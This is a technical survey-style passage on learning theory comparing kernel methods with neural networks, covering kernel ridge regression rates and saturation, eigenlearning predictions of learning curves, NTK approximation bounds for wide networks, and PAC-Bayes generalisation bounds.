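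Banerjee and Sarkar also combine the two methods by training a separate small network on the k nearest neighbours of each new input. For Lipschitz targets, the error at a given input shrinks with the number of examples at the same rate as a plain local average's, up to logarithmic factors, as expected from the lower bound. Working locally can still help in practice, at least in one dimension, where close neighbours are plentiful. On 1,000 noisy examples of a curve that oscillates quickly at one end, the local networks had a median squared error of 0.003, against 0.023 for one network trained on all the data.

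The CIFAR-10 comparisons fit this account. Nearest neighbours and networks used the same photographs, so both could benefit from any low-dimensional structure in them. Smoothness of the target could explain part of the networks' lead over nearest neighbours, since local averages make little use of it, but kernel methods can use it too.

The remaining possibility is structure in how the target depends on the input. Suppose the inputs fill all d dimensions, but the target changes in only one direction. Ordinary nearest neighbours still requires examples to be close in every direction, even though most directions are irrelevant. *An Oracle Property of The Nadaraya-Watson Kernel Estimator* (2017) shows that the choice of distance causes this problem. It replaces the single bandwidth h with a matrix that can stretch or ignore any direction, and chooses the matrix by testing predictions on held-out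 examples. The rate at which error falls as examples are added then depends on the number of directions that affect the target, not on the number of input variables.

This method still averages labels, but the labels now help determine which examples count as close, so it is no longer a linear estimator. Finding the matrix is also demanding, because it has about 4.7 million free entries for inputs with 3,072 variables.

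## What can kernel ridge regression learn, and where does it stop?

Local averaging gains nothing from smoothness in the target beyond two derivatives. Kernel ridge regression can exploit much greater smoothness, given a suitable kernel, but with most common kernels it still needs an enormous number of samples when the inputs have many dimensions. Both this strength and this limit follow from the kernel's eigenfunctions, which determine the parts of a target that kernel ridge regression learns first.

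### What a kernel learns first

An eigenfunction of a kernel k is a function φ that keeps its shape when we average it with the kernel as the weight:

E[k(x, x′)φ(x′)] = μφ(x).

The average is over random inputs x′, and μ is the eigenvalue. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly around a circle and the kernel is a Gaussian similarity, which depends only on distance. The eigenfunctions are then a constant and the sine and cosine waves around the circle. Averaging over nearby points hardly changes a slow wave, so its eigenvalue is relatively large, but it mostly cancels out a fast wave, whose eigenvalue is therefore small.

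We number the eigenfunctions φ₁, φ₂, … from the largest eigenvalue down and scale each to have an average square of one. They are orthogonal, and the kernel equals Σᵢ μᵢφᵢ(x)φᵢ(x′), so KRR is penalised linear regression on the features √μᵢ φᵢ(x). A function Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ has squared norm Σᵢ aᵢ²/μᵢ, which makes components with small eigenvalues expensive. If the target is f∗ = Σᵢ vᵢφᵢ and data are unlimited, KRR minimises

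(vᵢ − aᵢ)² + λaᵢ²/μᵢ

for each component separately. The solution is aᵢ = vᵢμᵢ/(μᵢ + λ). KRR therefore keeps nearly all of a component whose eigenvalue is far above λ, and almost nothing of one whose eigenvalue is far below it. The eigenfunctions and their order depend on the kernel and the distribution of inputs, but never on the labels.

### How fast the error falls

The rate for KRR depends on the size of the RKHS and on how well the target fits the kernel. The usual measure of size is the effective dimension,

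N(λ) = Σᵢ μᵢ/(μᵢ + λ),

which adds up the fractions that KRR keeps and so roughly counts the eigenvalues above λ. Theorists assume that N(λ) grows no faster than λ^(−γ) as λ shrinks, for some γ between 0 and 1. This holds if μᵢ falls like i^(−1/γ). A larger γ means a larger RKHS.

The source condition describes how well the target fits the kernel. It requires the target's coefficients to satisfy vᵢ = μᵢ^β uᵢ, where the μᵢ are the kernel's eigenvalues and the sum of the uᵢ² is finite. A large β means that the target has little weight on components with small eigenvalues. At β = ½, the condition holds exactly when the target belongs to the RKHS, meaning that its RKHS norm is finite. Targets that satisfy the condition only for a smaller β lie outside the RKHS.

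To derive the rate, we again balance bias against variance. Shrinkage removes a fraction λ/(μᵢ + λ) of each component, which leaves a squared bias of

Σᵢ (λμᵢ^β/(μᵢ + λ))² uᵢ².

For β ≤ 1, the term in brackets is never more than λ^β, so the squared bias is at most of order λ^(2β). Label noise of variance σ² adds about σ²/n for each component that KRR keeps, or σ²λ^(−γ)/n in total. The two have the same order when λ is proportional to n^(−1/(2β+γ)), and the excess risk is then of order

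n^(−2β/(2β+γ)).

Caponnetto and De Vito proved in *Optimal Rates for Regularized Least-Squares Algorithm* (2006) that KRR reaches this rate for β between ½ and 1, and that no method has a faster worst-case rate on the same class of targets. Targets outside the RKHS are harder to analyse. *Optimal Rates of Distributed Regression with Imperfect Kernels* (2020) reported that nobody had verified the rate for them, but *On the Saturation Effect of Kernel Ridge Regression* (Li, Zhang and Lin, 2024) states it for every β up to 1.

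The formula also explains Wu's two bounds from the first section. For a target with β = ½, the rate is n^(−1/(1+γ)), which is close to 1/√n when γ is near 1 and approaches 1/n as γ falls to 0. If we know nothing about the eigenvalues, 1/√n is the best rate we can guarantee. The same rates apply to networks wide enough to train lazily.

### How far smoothness helps

A Sobolev space of order t consists, roughly, of the functions with t derivatives, and it is an RKHS if t is more than d/2. When the inputs fill a region evenly, the eigenvalues of its kernel fall like i^(−2t/d), so γ = d/(2t). A target with s derivatives has β = s/(2t). Putting these into the exponent gives

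2β/(2β + γ) = (s/t)/(s/t + d/(2t)) = 2s/(2s + d),

which is the minimax exponent that Stone found for targets with s derivatives. The kernel's own order t has cancelled out, so one kernel can achieve the best rate for many levels of smoothness, with only λ to adjust. KRR is adaptive to smoothness in this sense.

For example, with ten input variables, a target with ten derivatives and a kernel of order six, the exponent is ⅔. Ignoring constants, kernel ridge regression then needs about 1,000 examples to reach an excess risk of 0.01, while local averaging needs about 10 million.

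KRR stops adapting to the target's smoothness at β = 1, or s = 2t. It shrinks even its largest component by a fraction λ/(μ₁ + λ), so the squared bias stays of order λ² however smooth the target is. Balancing this against the variance, which is of order λ^(−γ)/n, gives an error of order n^(−2/(2+γ)). Theorists call this limit saturation and had conjectured for decades that no choice of λ could beat it. Li and colleagues proved this for any fixed non-zero target with β ≥ 1, noisy labels and a reasonably regular kernel. Once n is large enough, KRR's error is at least of this order, however λ shrinks as n grows.

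Saturation is a fairly minor limitation. With twenty derivatives in the example above, the minimax exponent is 0.8 and KRR reaches only 0.71, so KRR needs about 680 examples instead of 320 to reach an excess risk of 0.01. A smoother kernel raises this maximum exponent, and some other kernel algorithms, such as gradient descent with early stopping, avoid saturation by shrinking the leading components less. Saturation comes from the ridge penalty, so it cannot explain why networks do better than kernel methods in general.

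The curse of dimensionality is a more serious obstacle. If a target belongs to the RKHS, KRR's error falls at least as fast as 1/√n whatever the number of variables, d. But a Sobolev RKHS contains only functions with more than d/2 derivatives, so the smoothness required for membership grows with dimension. For the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, the target would need more than 1,536 derivatives.

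These rates are also for fixed d as n grows, and they describe the error on the worst target in a class. They give little information about the error on a particular target with, for instance, 1,000 variables and 50,000 examples.

### Predicting the error itself

A different theory estimates KRR's average error for a given target and sample size. In *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (2020), Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan calculated this error from the eigenvalues, using approximation methods from Gaussian process research. In *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021), Simon, Dickens and colleagues gave a simpler derivation, consistent with earlier work by Canatar and colleagues (2021).

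The central quantity is an effective threshold κ, the positive solution of

Σᵢ μᵢ/(μᵢ + κ) + nλ/κ = n.

Multiplying by κ/n turns this into κ = λ + κN(κ)/n. With limited data, KRR therefore behaves as if its penalty were larger than the λ that we chose. As n grows, κ falls towards λ. The learnability of component i is

Lᵢ = μᵢ/(μᵢ + κ),

the fraction of that component which the prediction contains on average. This is the same shrinkage as before, with κ in place of λ. The expected test error, including the noise in the test labels, is

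[n/(n − Σᵢ Lᵢ²)] × [Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ² + σ²].

The first bracket is always at least one and accounts for how much predictions vary from one training set to another. The second contains the parts of the target that KRR misses, plus the noise.

Consider a kernel with ten eigenfunctions of eigenvalue 1 and a thousand of eigenvalue 0.01. There are n = 100 noiseless examples, and λ is practically zero. Then κ = 0.1 solves the threshold equation, because

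10 × 1/1.1 + 1,000 × 0.01/0.11 = 9.1 + 90.9 = 100.

Each of the ten leading eigenfunctions has a learnability of 0.91, and each of the others has 0.09. The first bracket in the error formula is 1.2. If the target is one of the leading eigenfunctions, the test error is 1.2 × 0.09² ≈ 0.01. If it is one of the others, the error is 1.2 × 0.91² ≈ 0.99, hardly better than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. The kernel, the inputs and the number of examples are the same in both cases. With five times as many examples, the error on the harder target would still be 0.52.

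The learnabilities in the example add up to 100, the number of training examples. Simon and colleagues proved that the learnabilities over any complete set of orthogonal functions sum to n when λ is zero and to less than n otherwise. Increasing one eigenvalue makes that component easier to learn but can only make the others harder, so no kernel does well on every target. In a small test on ten points around a circle, the result held approximately for wide networks.

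The law is exact, but the error formula is approximate because its derivation treats the values of the eigenfunctions as independent Gaussian variables, which they are not for real data. The formula's accuracy in practice therefore has to be measured experimentally.

### From image statistics to learning curves

To use the formula on real images, we need the kernel's eigenfunctions. The obvious method is to compute a large similarity table and extract the eigenfunctions from it numerically. *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) presents a shortcut for rotation-invariant kernels, whose values do not change when both inputs are rotated in the same way. These include the Gaussian kernel and the NTK of a fully connected network.

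Their shortcut starts from the principal components of the data, the uncorrelated directions along which the images vary. If the data were Gaussian, the eigenfunctions would be approximately Hermite polynomials (a standard orthogonal family) in these components. Each eigenvalue would be a product of the components' variances, times a constant that depends on the kernel and the polynomial's degree. For example, if two components have variances of 1 and 0.1, the eigenvalues for their three quadratic terms are in the ratio 1 : 0.1 : 0.01. KRR learns the square of the first component first, then the product of the two components, then the square of the second. Karkada and colleagues proved this description in limiting cases, such as a very wide Gaussian kernel on Gaussian data, and then tested it on non-Gaussian images.

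They reported that predicted learning curves closely matched measured ones on CIFAR-5m, photographs of house numbers and a small-image version of ImageNet. The targets included artificial polynomials and real labels, such as vehicle or animal. For polynomial targets, they also predicted the number of examples needed to halve the error, including the constant factor that rates leave out. Predictions that ignored the components' unequal variances were clearly wrong.

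The agreement broke down for narrow kernels and weakened on handwritten digits and on a table of mushroom attributes, whose components look much less Gaussian. The NTK and another sharply peaked kernel also needed data that vary substantially in many directions, and several image experiments evened out the variances and rescaled every image to the same length beforehand. The method also needs 80,000 labelled images to estimate the target's coefficients. It explains a kernel's learning curve up to about that many examples, but cannot use a small sample to forecast performance on far more data.

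The same eigenvalues predicted the order in which networks learned polynomials, even when the networks changed their features. Karkada and colleagues trained networks on a continual supply of new examples and measured how long each took to reach a low error. In lazy training, where the features stay nearly fixed, this time was inversely proportional to the eigenvalue, as kernel theory predicts. In rich training, where the features change, it was inversely proportional to the eigenvalue's square root. A component with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller therefore took about ten times as long to learn in rich training, compared with 100 times as long in lazy training.

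### The polynomial-degree limit

The weakness of fixed kernels is clearest when the inputs are uniform on a sphere in d dimensions and the kernel is rotation-invariant. The kernel's eigenfunctions are then polynomials, grouped by degree. By symmetry, all those of the same degree have the same eigenvalue, so the kernel cannot favour one quadratic function over another.

Combined with the law on learnability, this gives a simple lower bound on the test error. If B independent polynomials have the same degree, they share a total learnability of at most n, so each has at most n/B. Simon and colleagues also proved that, for a target with an average square of one, the test error is at least (1 − L)², where L is the target's learnability. The table shows the resulting bounds for d = 1,000. A zero means the argument gives no useful bound.

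| Degree of target | Independent polynomials | Least error with 50,000 examples | Least error with 1 million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 500,499 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 3 | 167,166,000 | 0.9994 | 0.988 |

With as many examples as CIFAR-10 has, such a kernel could learn a linear target but would remove at most a fifth of the error on a quadratic one. On a cubic target, it would do almost no better than predicting zero, and this bound rules out an accurate fit with fewer than about 167 million examples.

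For large d, the number of polynomials of degree k is close to d^k/k!, so each further degree requires a sample size larger by a factor of order d. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) proved in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* that when n is well above d^k and well below d^(k+1), KRR learns the part of the target with degree up to k almost perfectly and essentially nothing of the rest. A very small λ is enough for this. Plotted against log n, the error looks like a staircase.

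Their lower bound covers every predictor of the form Σᵢ aᵢk(x, xᵢ), even if the coefficients aᵢ are chosen with full knowledge of the target. Better tuning or a different loss function therefore cannot bring the error below it. A smooth target does not avoid the bound either, since polynomials have derivatives of all orders. The theorem describes the limit as d and n grow together, but unlike a minimax bound, it applies to each target separately.

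Some of this difficulty is unavoidable, because an arbitrary quadratic function of 1,000 variables has about half a million coefficients, and any method needs a comparable number of examples to determine them all. But a rotation-invariant kernel needs just as many examples when the quadratic depends on only one variable. Ghorbani and colleagues give the cubic x₁³ − 3x₁, on which such a kernel cannot beat a constant prediction until n is close to d³. A kernel could avoid this by first learning which direction matters, but it would then no longer be fixed.

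### When the inputs have structure

If the inputs to real problems were like this, kernels could hardly score within a few points of networks on CIFAR-10. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, explained the apparent conflict by changing the distribution of the inputs. In their model, the target depends on d₀ of the d directions. The inputs have variance r² in each of these relevant directions and variance 1 in each of the others. KRR then behaves as if the number of dimensions were

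D = max(d₀, d/r²).

(D is also called an effective dimension, but it is not the N(λ) defined above.) The ratio d/r² compares the total variance of the irrelevant directions with the variance of a single relevant one. If it is small, the kernel's measure of similarity between two inputs depends almost entirely on the relevant directions.

Learning the degree-k part of the target now takes about D^k examples instead of d^k, ignoring constant factors. With d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16, as in the paper's simulations, equal variances give D = 1,024, and a cubic needs about 10⁹ examples. Increasing the variance of the relevant directions to 16 reduces D to 64 and the number of examples to about 260,000. At a variance of 64, D is 16 and the kernel needs about 4,000 examples, as many as it would need if given only the relevant directions.

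They also proved that the error of the best two-layer network of a given size does not depend on r, because a network's neurons can point in the relevant directions even if the inputs hardly vary along them. This result covers approximation, not training. In simulations with up to 100,000 examples, the trained network had a much lower test error than KRR with the corresponding NTK. Its error still rose as r fell, though more slowly than KRR's, and the researchers did not explain the rise.

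Images plausibly resemble the favourable case. Most of the variation in a photograph comes from its low spatial frequencies, the broad patches of light and dark, and these also carry much of the information about what it shows. Ghorbani and colleagues (2020) tested this idea on Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 small greyscale training images of clothing. They added noise to the high frequencies of the training and test images, so that the irrelevant directions varied more. A two-layer network and its kernels had similar accuracy on the original images, but the kernels lost accuracy much faster as the noise increased.

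They repeated the test on greyscale CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cats. The network was 0.6 percentage points more accurate than its NTK without noise, and 4.5 points more accurate when the noise was three times as strong as the image. There were only 2,000 test images, so the smaller gap is about 12 images and could easily be chance, while the larger is about 90.

Another experiment replaced the low frequencies with random noise that had the same means and covariances. The images still varied most in those directions, but the variation was no longer related to the label. Kernels again lost accuracy faster than networks, both on Fashion-MNIST and on CIFAR-10, where a small convolutional network was compared with its NTK. The theorem does not cover the convolutional kernel, which is not rotation-invariant, so the CIFAR-10 result supports the general idea but does not test the formula for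 D.

These experiments suggest that the gap on ordinary photographs is modest because the directions in which photographs vary most are also useful for recognising objects. A fixed kernel therefore already gives weight to much of the relevant information. Its disadvantage grows when the label depends on directions in which the inputs vary little.

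## What do bounds for smooth and noise-smoothed networks prove?

The limits in the previous section apply to kernels. Researchers have also proved error bounds for networks, and many of these are for smooth or noise-smoothed networks. A smooth network has an activation function with bounded derivatives, such as tanh. A noise-smoothed network averages one network's predictions over random noise in its inputs or weights, and its activation function need not be smooth. The sharpest rates for smooth networks come from showing that the network behaves like a kernel method. Bounds based on weight noise do not rely on this resemblance, but they are usually far above the network's actual error.

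### How a smooth network inherits its kernel's rate

In *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a fully connected network with L hidden layers of m neurons each. The inputs lie on a sphere in d dimensions and the labels lie between −1 and 1. Training adjusts the hidden weights and leaves the output weights fixed. The neurons in the last hidden layer start in pairs with equal incoming weights and opposite output weights, so the network's output starts at zero.

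They compare this network with kernel gradient descent, which builds a function g step by step. It starts from g = 0 and repeats the update

g ← g − (η/n) Σᵢ (g(xᵢ) − yᵢ) K(xᵢ, ·),

where η is the step size and K is the network's NTK at infinite width. After T steps, the training time ηT plays roughly the same role as 1/λ in KRR, so stopping early has a similar effect to a large penalty.

Their main theorem bounds the average squared difference between the two predictors after T steps. Up to logarithmic factors, it is at most of order

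C^L d(ηT)⁴/m,

where C depends on the activation function. The proof has three steps:

1. The network stays close to its linearisation. Bounded derivatives keep the network's curvature small near the initial weights, and the weights travel a squared distance of at most 4ηT. The squared difference is at most of order (ηT)³/m.
2. The linearisation stays close to kernel gradient descent with the finite network's own NTK. They differ slightly because the real network computes its gradients at the current weights, not the initial ones. This adds a term of order (ηT)⁴/m.
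3. The finite network's NTK is close to K. The two kernels differ by about √(d/m) at most, for every pair of inputs, and training magnifies the difference by a factor of at most (ηT)². Squaring gives d(ηT)⁴/m.

Smoothness mainly reduces the width required. In the third step, the kernel difference shrinks like m^(−1/2), compared with m^(−1/6) in an earlier result for deep ReLU networks. Ignoring constants, reducing the difference to 0.01 takes 10⁴ neurons per layer at the first rate and 10¹² at the second.

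Kernel gradient descent reaches the minimax rate n^(−2β/(2β+γ)) when ηT is about n^(1/(2β+γ)). (As before, β measures how well the target fits the kernel and γ the size of the RKHS.) The network reaches the same rate if its distance from the kernel predictor is no larger than this. Substituting for ηT in the bound shows that the width must be at least of order

d n^((2β+4)/(2β+γ)),

times C^L and logarithmic factors. The theorem requires 2β + γ > 1. It has no upper limit on β, because gradient descent with early stopping avoids the saturation of KRR.

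### How wide is wide enough?

When β = ½ and γ = 1, the target belongs to the RKHS and we know nothing about how fast the eigenvalues fall. With n = 10,000 examples, the rate is 1/√n = 0.01 and the training time is about 100. The required width, before constants, is n^(5/2) = 10¹⁰ times the number of input variables d, so 100 input variables would require a trillion neurons in each hidden layer. The weight vector would move a distance of at most about 20 during training, although its initial length is at least of the order of the width.

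The theorem does not give a useful error bound at this sample size either. Its full statement includes a factor of log⁴(n/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure, and this factor is more than 7,000 for n = 10,000.

Zhou and colleagues compare their result with four earlier ones. Nitanda and Suzuki (2021) and Nguyen and Mücke (2024) proved the same rate for networks with one hidden layer. Kohler (2026) and Kohler and Krzyżak (2026) studied deep networks, but their predictor is a weighted sum of many small networks, whose number grows with n. Their rate is nearly n^(−2s/(2s+d)), Stone's rate for targets with s derivatives. Some of the results concern stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from one or a few examples at each step. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

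| Result | Training | Required width | Width for β = ½, γ = 1, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitanda and Suzuki, one hidden layer | SGD, one pass | exponential in n | about e^10,000 |
| Nguyen and Mücke, one hidden layer | gradient descent | d⁵ n^(max(2β, 3−4β)/(2β+γ)) | 100 d⁵ |
| Kohler; Kohler and Krzyżak, sums of deep networks | gradient descent; SGD | n^(cL(2s+d)⁴), c constant | different assumptions |
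| Zhou and colleagues, one deep network | gradient descent | d n^((2β+4)/(2β+γ)) | 10¹⁰ d |
| Zhou and colleagues, one deep network | SGD | d n^((2β+5)/(2β+γ)) | 10¹² d |

For fewer than 100 input variables, the bound for one hidden layer requires a narrower network than the bound for deep networks. Of the requirements that are polynomial in n, the one for sums of deep networks is by far the largest. With one derivative and ten input variables, the exponent of n is 20,736 times cL.

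These widths are sufficient but probably not necessary. Zhou and colleagues trained networks with 64 to 512 neurons per layer on a simple target with five input variables. The wider the network, the closer its predictions were to those of kernel gradient descent, although every width was far below what the theorem requires.

### Why the result cannot show an advantage over kernels

The approximation bound also limits how well the network can perform, because a network that nearly matches its kernel must fail wherever the kernel fails. For example, K is rotation-invariant, so the polynomial-degree limit from the previous section also applies to a network this wide.

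Reaching the minimax rate does not change this conclusion. A network could beat that rate on a narrower set of targets only if its training departs from the kernel's, and the proof requires its training to stay close to the kernel's. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this restriction and describe guarantees for networks with substantial feature learning as an important open problem.

The theorem shows that a network need not do worse than its kernel. With enough width and a suitable stopping time, gradient descent does not get stuck at a poor solution, even though the empirical risk is non-convex.

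### What happens when training continues too long

The guarantee depends on stopping early. In the example above, the training time is only √n, and the approximation theorem does not cover times much beyond n. *Generalization Ability of Wide Neural Networks on R* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2023) shows how longer training can go wrong in very wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a single input variable. The eigenvalues of the NTK here fall like 1/i², so γ = ½, and the minimax rate for a target in the RKHS is n^(−2/3). A network that stops training at the right time reaches this rate.

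If training continues until the network fits every noisy label, the result is very different. For equally spaced inputs, Lai and colleagues prove that the network then essentially draws straight lines between neighbouring data points. We can work out the cost. At a fraction t of the way between two points whose labels have independent noise of variance σ², the noise in the prediction has variance

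σ²[(1 − t)² + t²].

Averaged over t from 0 to 1, this is ⅔σ². More examples shorten the line segments but do not reduce this error.

This seems to conflict with experiments in which networks fit all their training labels and still predict well. Lai and colleagues suggest that many of those networks had not finished fitting. A classifier reaches 100% training accuracy as soon as every output is on the correct side of the decision threshold, which can happen long before the training loss nears zero. Researchers who end training at that point are unintentionally stopping early. The proof covers only one input variable and lazy training, so it does not rule out harmless interpolation in other settings.

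Overfitting can also make predictions fragile. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, measured error after an adversary moves each test input by up to a distance r. For targets with s derivatives, an idealised wide network with early stopping achieves the best possible rate,

r^(2 min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

The first term is the unavoidable error caused by the adversary's changes, and the second is the usual minimax rate. If the network trains until it interpolates, its error under such changes diverges.

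### Noise in the inputs

Adding random noise to the training inputs is a simple form of data augmentation. *Random Smoothing Regularization in Kernel Gradient Descent Learning* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2023) analyses its effect on kernel gradient descent. Averaging over the noise replaces the kernel with a smoother one, the convolution of the original kernel with the noise distribution.

The effect is easiest to see on a wave. If we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation v to x, the average of cos(ω(x + noise)) is

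exp(−v²ω²/2) cos(ωx).

For v = 0.1, a wave with ω = 10 keeps 61% of its height, while one with ω = 50 keeps about four millionths. The smoothed kernel therefore has much smaller eigenvalues for fast waves, so kernel gradient descent learns those waves later or not at all. This regularises the fit, because fitting random errors in the labels usually requires fast variation.

Adding noise to the inputs can correct a kernel that is too rough for its target, which is when KRR saturates. Ding and colleagues prove that with suitable noise and either early stopping or weight decay, kernel gradient descent nearly reaches the optimal rate for any combination of kernel and target smoothness above d/2. Weight decay greatly reduces the number of steps. They connect this to networks by noting that the NTK of a ReLU network is as rough as the Laplace kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖), so it could benefit from smoothing.

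If the inputs have an intrinsic dimension of only d₀, the excess risk falls like n^(−2s/(2s+d₀)), apart from logarithmic factors. With Gaussian noise, the bound on the square root of the excess risk includes a factor of (log n)^(d+1), where d is the number of input variables. For ten variables and 10,000 examples, this factor is about 4 × 10¹⁰. So although d does not affect the exponent of n, it can still make the bound useless for ordinary sample sizes.

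The smoothed predictor is still a kernel method. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, smoothing leaves a rotation-invariant kernel rotation-invariant. Such smoothing can favour slow variation over fast, but it cannot detect that only one input variable matters.

### Noise in the weights

Weight noise leads to a different kind of guarantee, from PAC-Bayes (probably approximately correct Bayes) theory, which does not require the network to behave like a kernel. The theory concerns a probability distribution Q over networks instead of a single network. To make a prediction, we use a network whose weights are drawn from Q. Let ê(Q) be the average error of networks drawn from Q on the training data, and e(Q) their average error on new data.

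Before seeing the data, we choose another distribution P, the prior. The PAC-Bayes theorem holds for any loss between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample, every distribution Q satisfies

e(Q) ≤ ê(Q) + √([KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)]/(2n)).

The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(w)/P(w)) over weights w drawn from Q. It measures how far the data have moved Q from the prior P. Since the theorem holds for every Q at once, we can choose Q after training.

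The proof starts with networks drawn from P, which do not depend on the data, so their training and test errors rarely differ by much. A standard inequality extends this to any Q, with a bound that loosens as KL(Q‖P) grows. A sharper version of the theorem drops the square root and bounds the test error implicitly, through a measure of how far it is from the training error. This gives much better bounds when the training error is small.

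Suppose P is a Gaussian centred on weights v, Q is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights w, and both have variance σ² for every weight. A draw from Q is w + ε, where ε is the noise, and

ln(Q/P) = (‖w + ε − v‖² − ‖ε‖²)/(2σ²) = (‖w − v‖² + 2ε·(w − v))/(2σ²).

The noise averages to zero, leaving

KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − v‖²/(2σ²).

If the trained weights are a distance of 10 from v and σ = 0.1, the penalty is 5,000. The number of weights is not in the formula, but it matters indirectly, because adding noise to more weights usually changes the output more. A larger σ reduces the penalty but raises the training error of the noisy networks. The bound is therefore best when the network lies in a wide region of weights that all fit the data well, often called a flat minimum.

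Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used this idea to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with far more weights than training examples. They trained ReLU networks with between 326,000 and 2.4 million weights to separate handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, using 55,000 images from MNIST. After ordinary training, they adjusted the centre of Q and the amount of noise in each weight to minimise the bound. They centred the prior on the random starting weights, so the penalty depended on how far the weights had moved since initialisation.

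For a network with one hidden layer of 600 neurons, the noisy version had a training error of 2.8% and a penalty of 5,144. The sharper theorem bounds its test error by 16.1%, while the square-root form would give about 24%. Across the architectures, the bounds ranged from 16% to 22%, compared with an error of 50% for guessing. They were several times higher than the noisy networks' actual test errors, which were about 3%. When Dziugaite and Roy replaced the labels with random ones, the penalty rose to about 201,000 and the bound became vacuous, as it should when there is nothing to learn.

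Harder tasks give much weaker bounds. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, report the first non-vacuous bounds on CIFAR-10 with priors that do not use the data. Their best bound on the error was 73.8%, for a small convolutional network with 9,946 weights, where guessing gives 90%. Bounds for networks with nine or more layers are still vacuous under such priors. The best kernels in the second section had an error of about 9% on CIFAR-10, so a bound of 73.8% does not show that the network is as accurate as those kernels.

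We can get much tighter bounds by using part of the training data to choose the prior. But García-Pérez and colleagues argue that on tasks such as CIFAR-10 this amounts to testing on held-out data. Nearly all the training uses the first part of the data, Q barely differs from P, and the rest of the data mainly serves to measure the error. They think PAC-Bayes theory in its current form is very unlikely to explain why deep learning works so well, because the penalty grows with the number of weights even when the network effectively uses far fewer dimensions.

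### From noisy draws to the trained network

The PAC-Bayes theorem bounds the average error of noisy draws from Q. If the loss is convex in the prediction, as squared loss is, the loss of the draws' average prediction is at most their average loss, so the bound also covers the noise-smoothed network. It does not cover the trained network at the centre of Q, which could make many errors even if most networks around it make few. Shrinking the noise to zero does not solve this, because the penalty ‖w − v‖²/(2σ²) would become infinite.

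In practice, the network at the centre often has a lower test error than the noisy networks drawn around it. In one MNIST experiment by García-Pérez and colleagues, the test error was 9.6% for the central network and 16.3% for the noisy ones. The 33.5% bound applied only to the noisy networks. Researchers have since tried several ways to extend the guarantee to a single network.

*A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (Viallard, Germain and colleagues, 2021) bounds the error of a single network drawn from Q and then kept. Its version for Gaussian noise doubles the penalty to ‖w − v‖²/σ² and adds a small logarithmic term. The guarantee covers the noisy weights w + ε, but still not w itself.

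A classifier's margin on an example is the output for the correct class minus the largest other output. If noise changes every output by less than a quarter of some value *a*, it changes the margin by less than *a*/2. Any example the trained network gets wrong must then have a margin below *a*/2 in the noisy networks, so a bound on how often they have such margins also bounds the trained network's error. The noise must be small enough for this to hold, but less noise means a larger penalty. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) develops a similar technique that makes fuller use of a network's resilience to noise.

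Lugosi and Neu (2022), in *Generalization Bounds via Convex Analysis*, bound the expected generalisation gap of the original network and add Gaussian noise to its weights only in the proof. They assume that the loss has bounded derivatives of every order in the weights. For one pass of SGD with a suitably small step size, the bound is of order √(p/n), where p is the number of weights. For the MNIST network with 600 neurons, √(p/n) is about 2.9, so the bound would be vacuous unless the constant were small.

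**Smoothness.** Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, calculate exactly what it costs to remove the noise. Let J be the trained network's risk minus the average risk of the noisy draws, and Ĵ the same difference on the training data. Then

R(w) − R̂(w) = [R(Q) − R̂(Q)] + [J − Ĵ],

where R is risk and R̂ is empirical risk. PAC-Bayes theory bounds the first bracket. If the network and loss are smooth, noise of variance σ² changes the average loss on any example by at most a constant times σ². This makes it possible to prove that the second bracket shrinks like 1/√n. Unlike some margin bounds, the result leaves no extra error term that remains as n grows.

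Lemire Paquin and colleagues tested the bound on MNIST, using smooth networks with one hidden layer. At the true sample size, both their bound and an earlier margin bound equalled 1, so they were vacuous. To compare the bounds, the researchers had to calculate them as if there were billions of examples. Both bounds then rose as the networks became wider, though theirs rose more slowly, while the actual test error fell slightly.

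## Which structure in a problem can a network use and a fixed kernel cannot?

A theorem that equates a network with its kernel cannot show that the network is better. To show an advantage, we need target functions that a network can learn from few examples and a kernel cannot. Polynomials and kernel methods can approximate any continuous function, just as large networks can, so Parhi and Ongie (2026), in *A Function-Space Tour of Data Science*, call this common explanation of networks' success "meaningless". The advantage depends on how large the weights must be and how many examples it takes to determine them. The results below mostly concern the network that fits best under some limit on its weights or size, whether or not training can find it.

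### Measuring a network by its weights

Take a ReLU network with one hidden layer, and inputs within a distance of 1 from the origin. Rescale each neuron so that ‖w‖² + b² = 1, and adjust its output weight η to compensate. The variation norm of a function f is the smallest total output weight,

V(f) = inf (|η₁| + |η₂| + …),

over all ways of writing f as a sum of such neurons, including infinite sums. A million copies of one neuron, each with an output weight of one millionth, have a variation norm of at most 1, just like the single neuron.

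Bach (2014), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, considers all functions with V(f) ≤ D and a loss whose slope is at most G. The largest gap between risk and empirical risk over this whole class is, on average, at most

4GD/√n.

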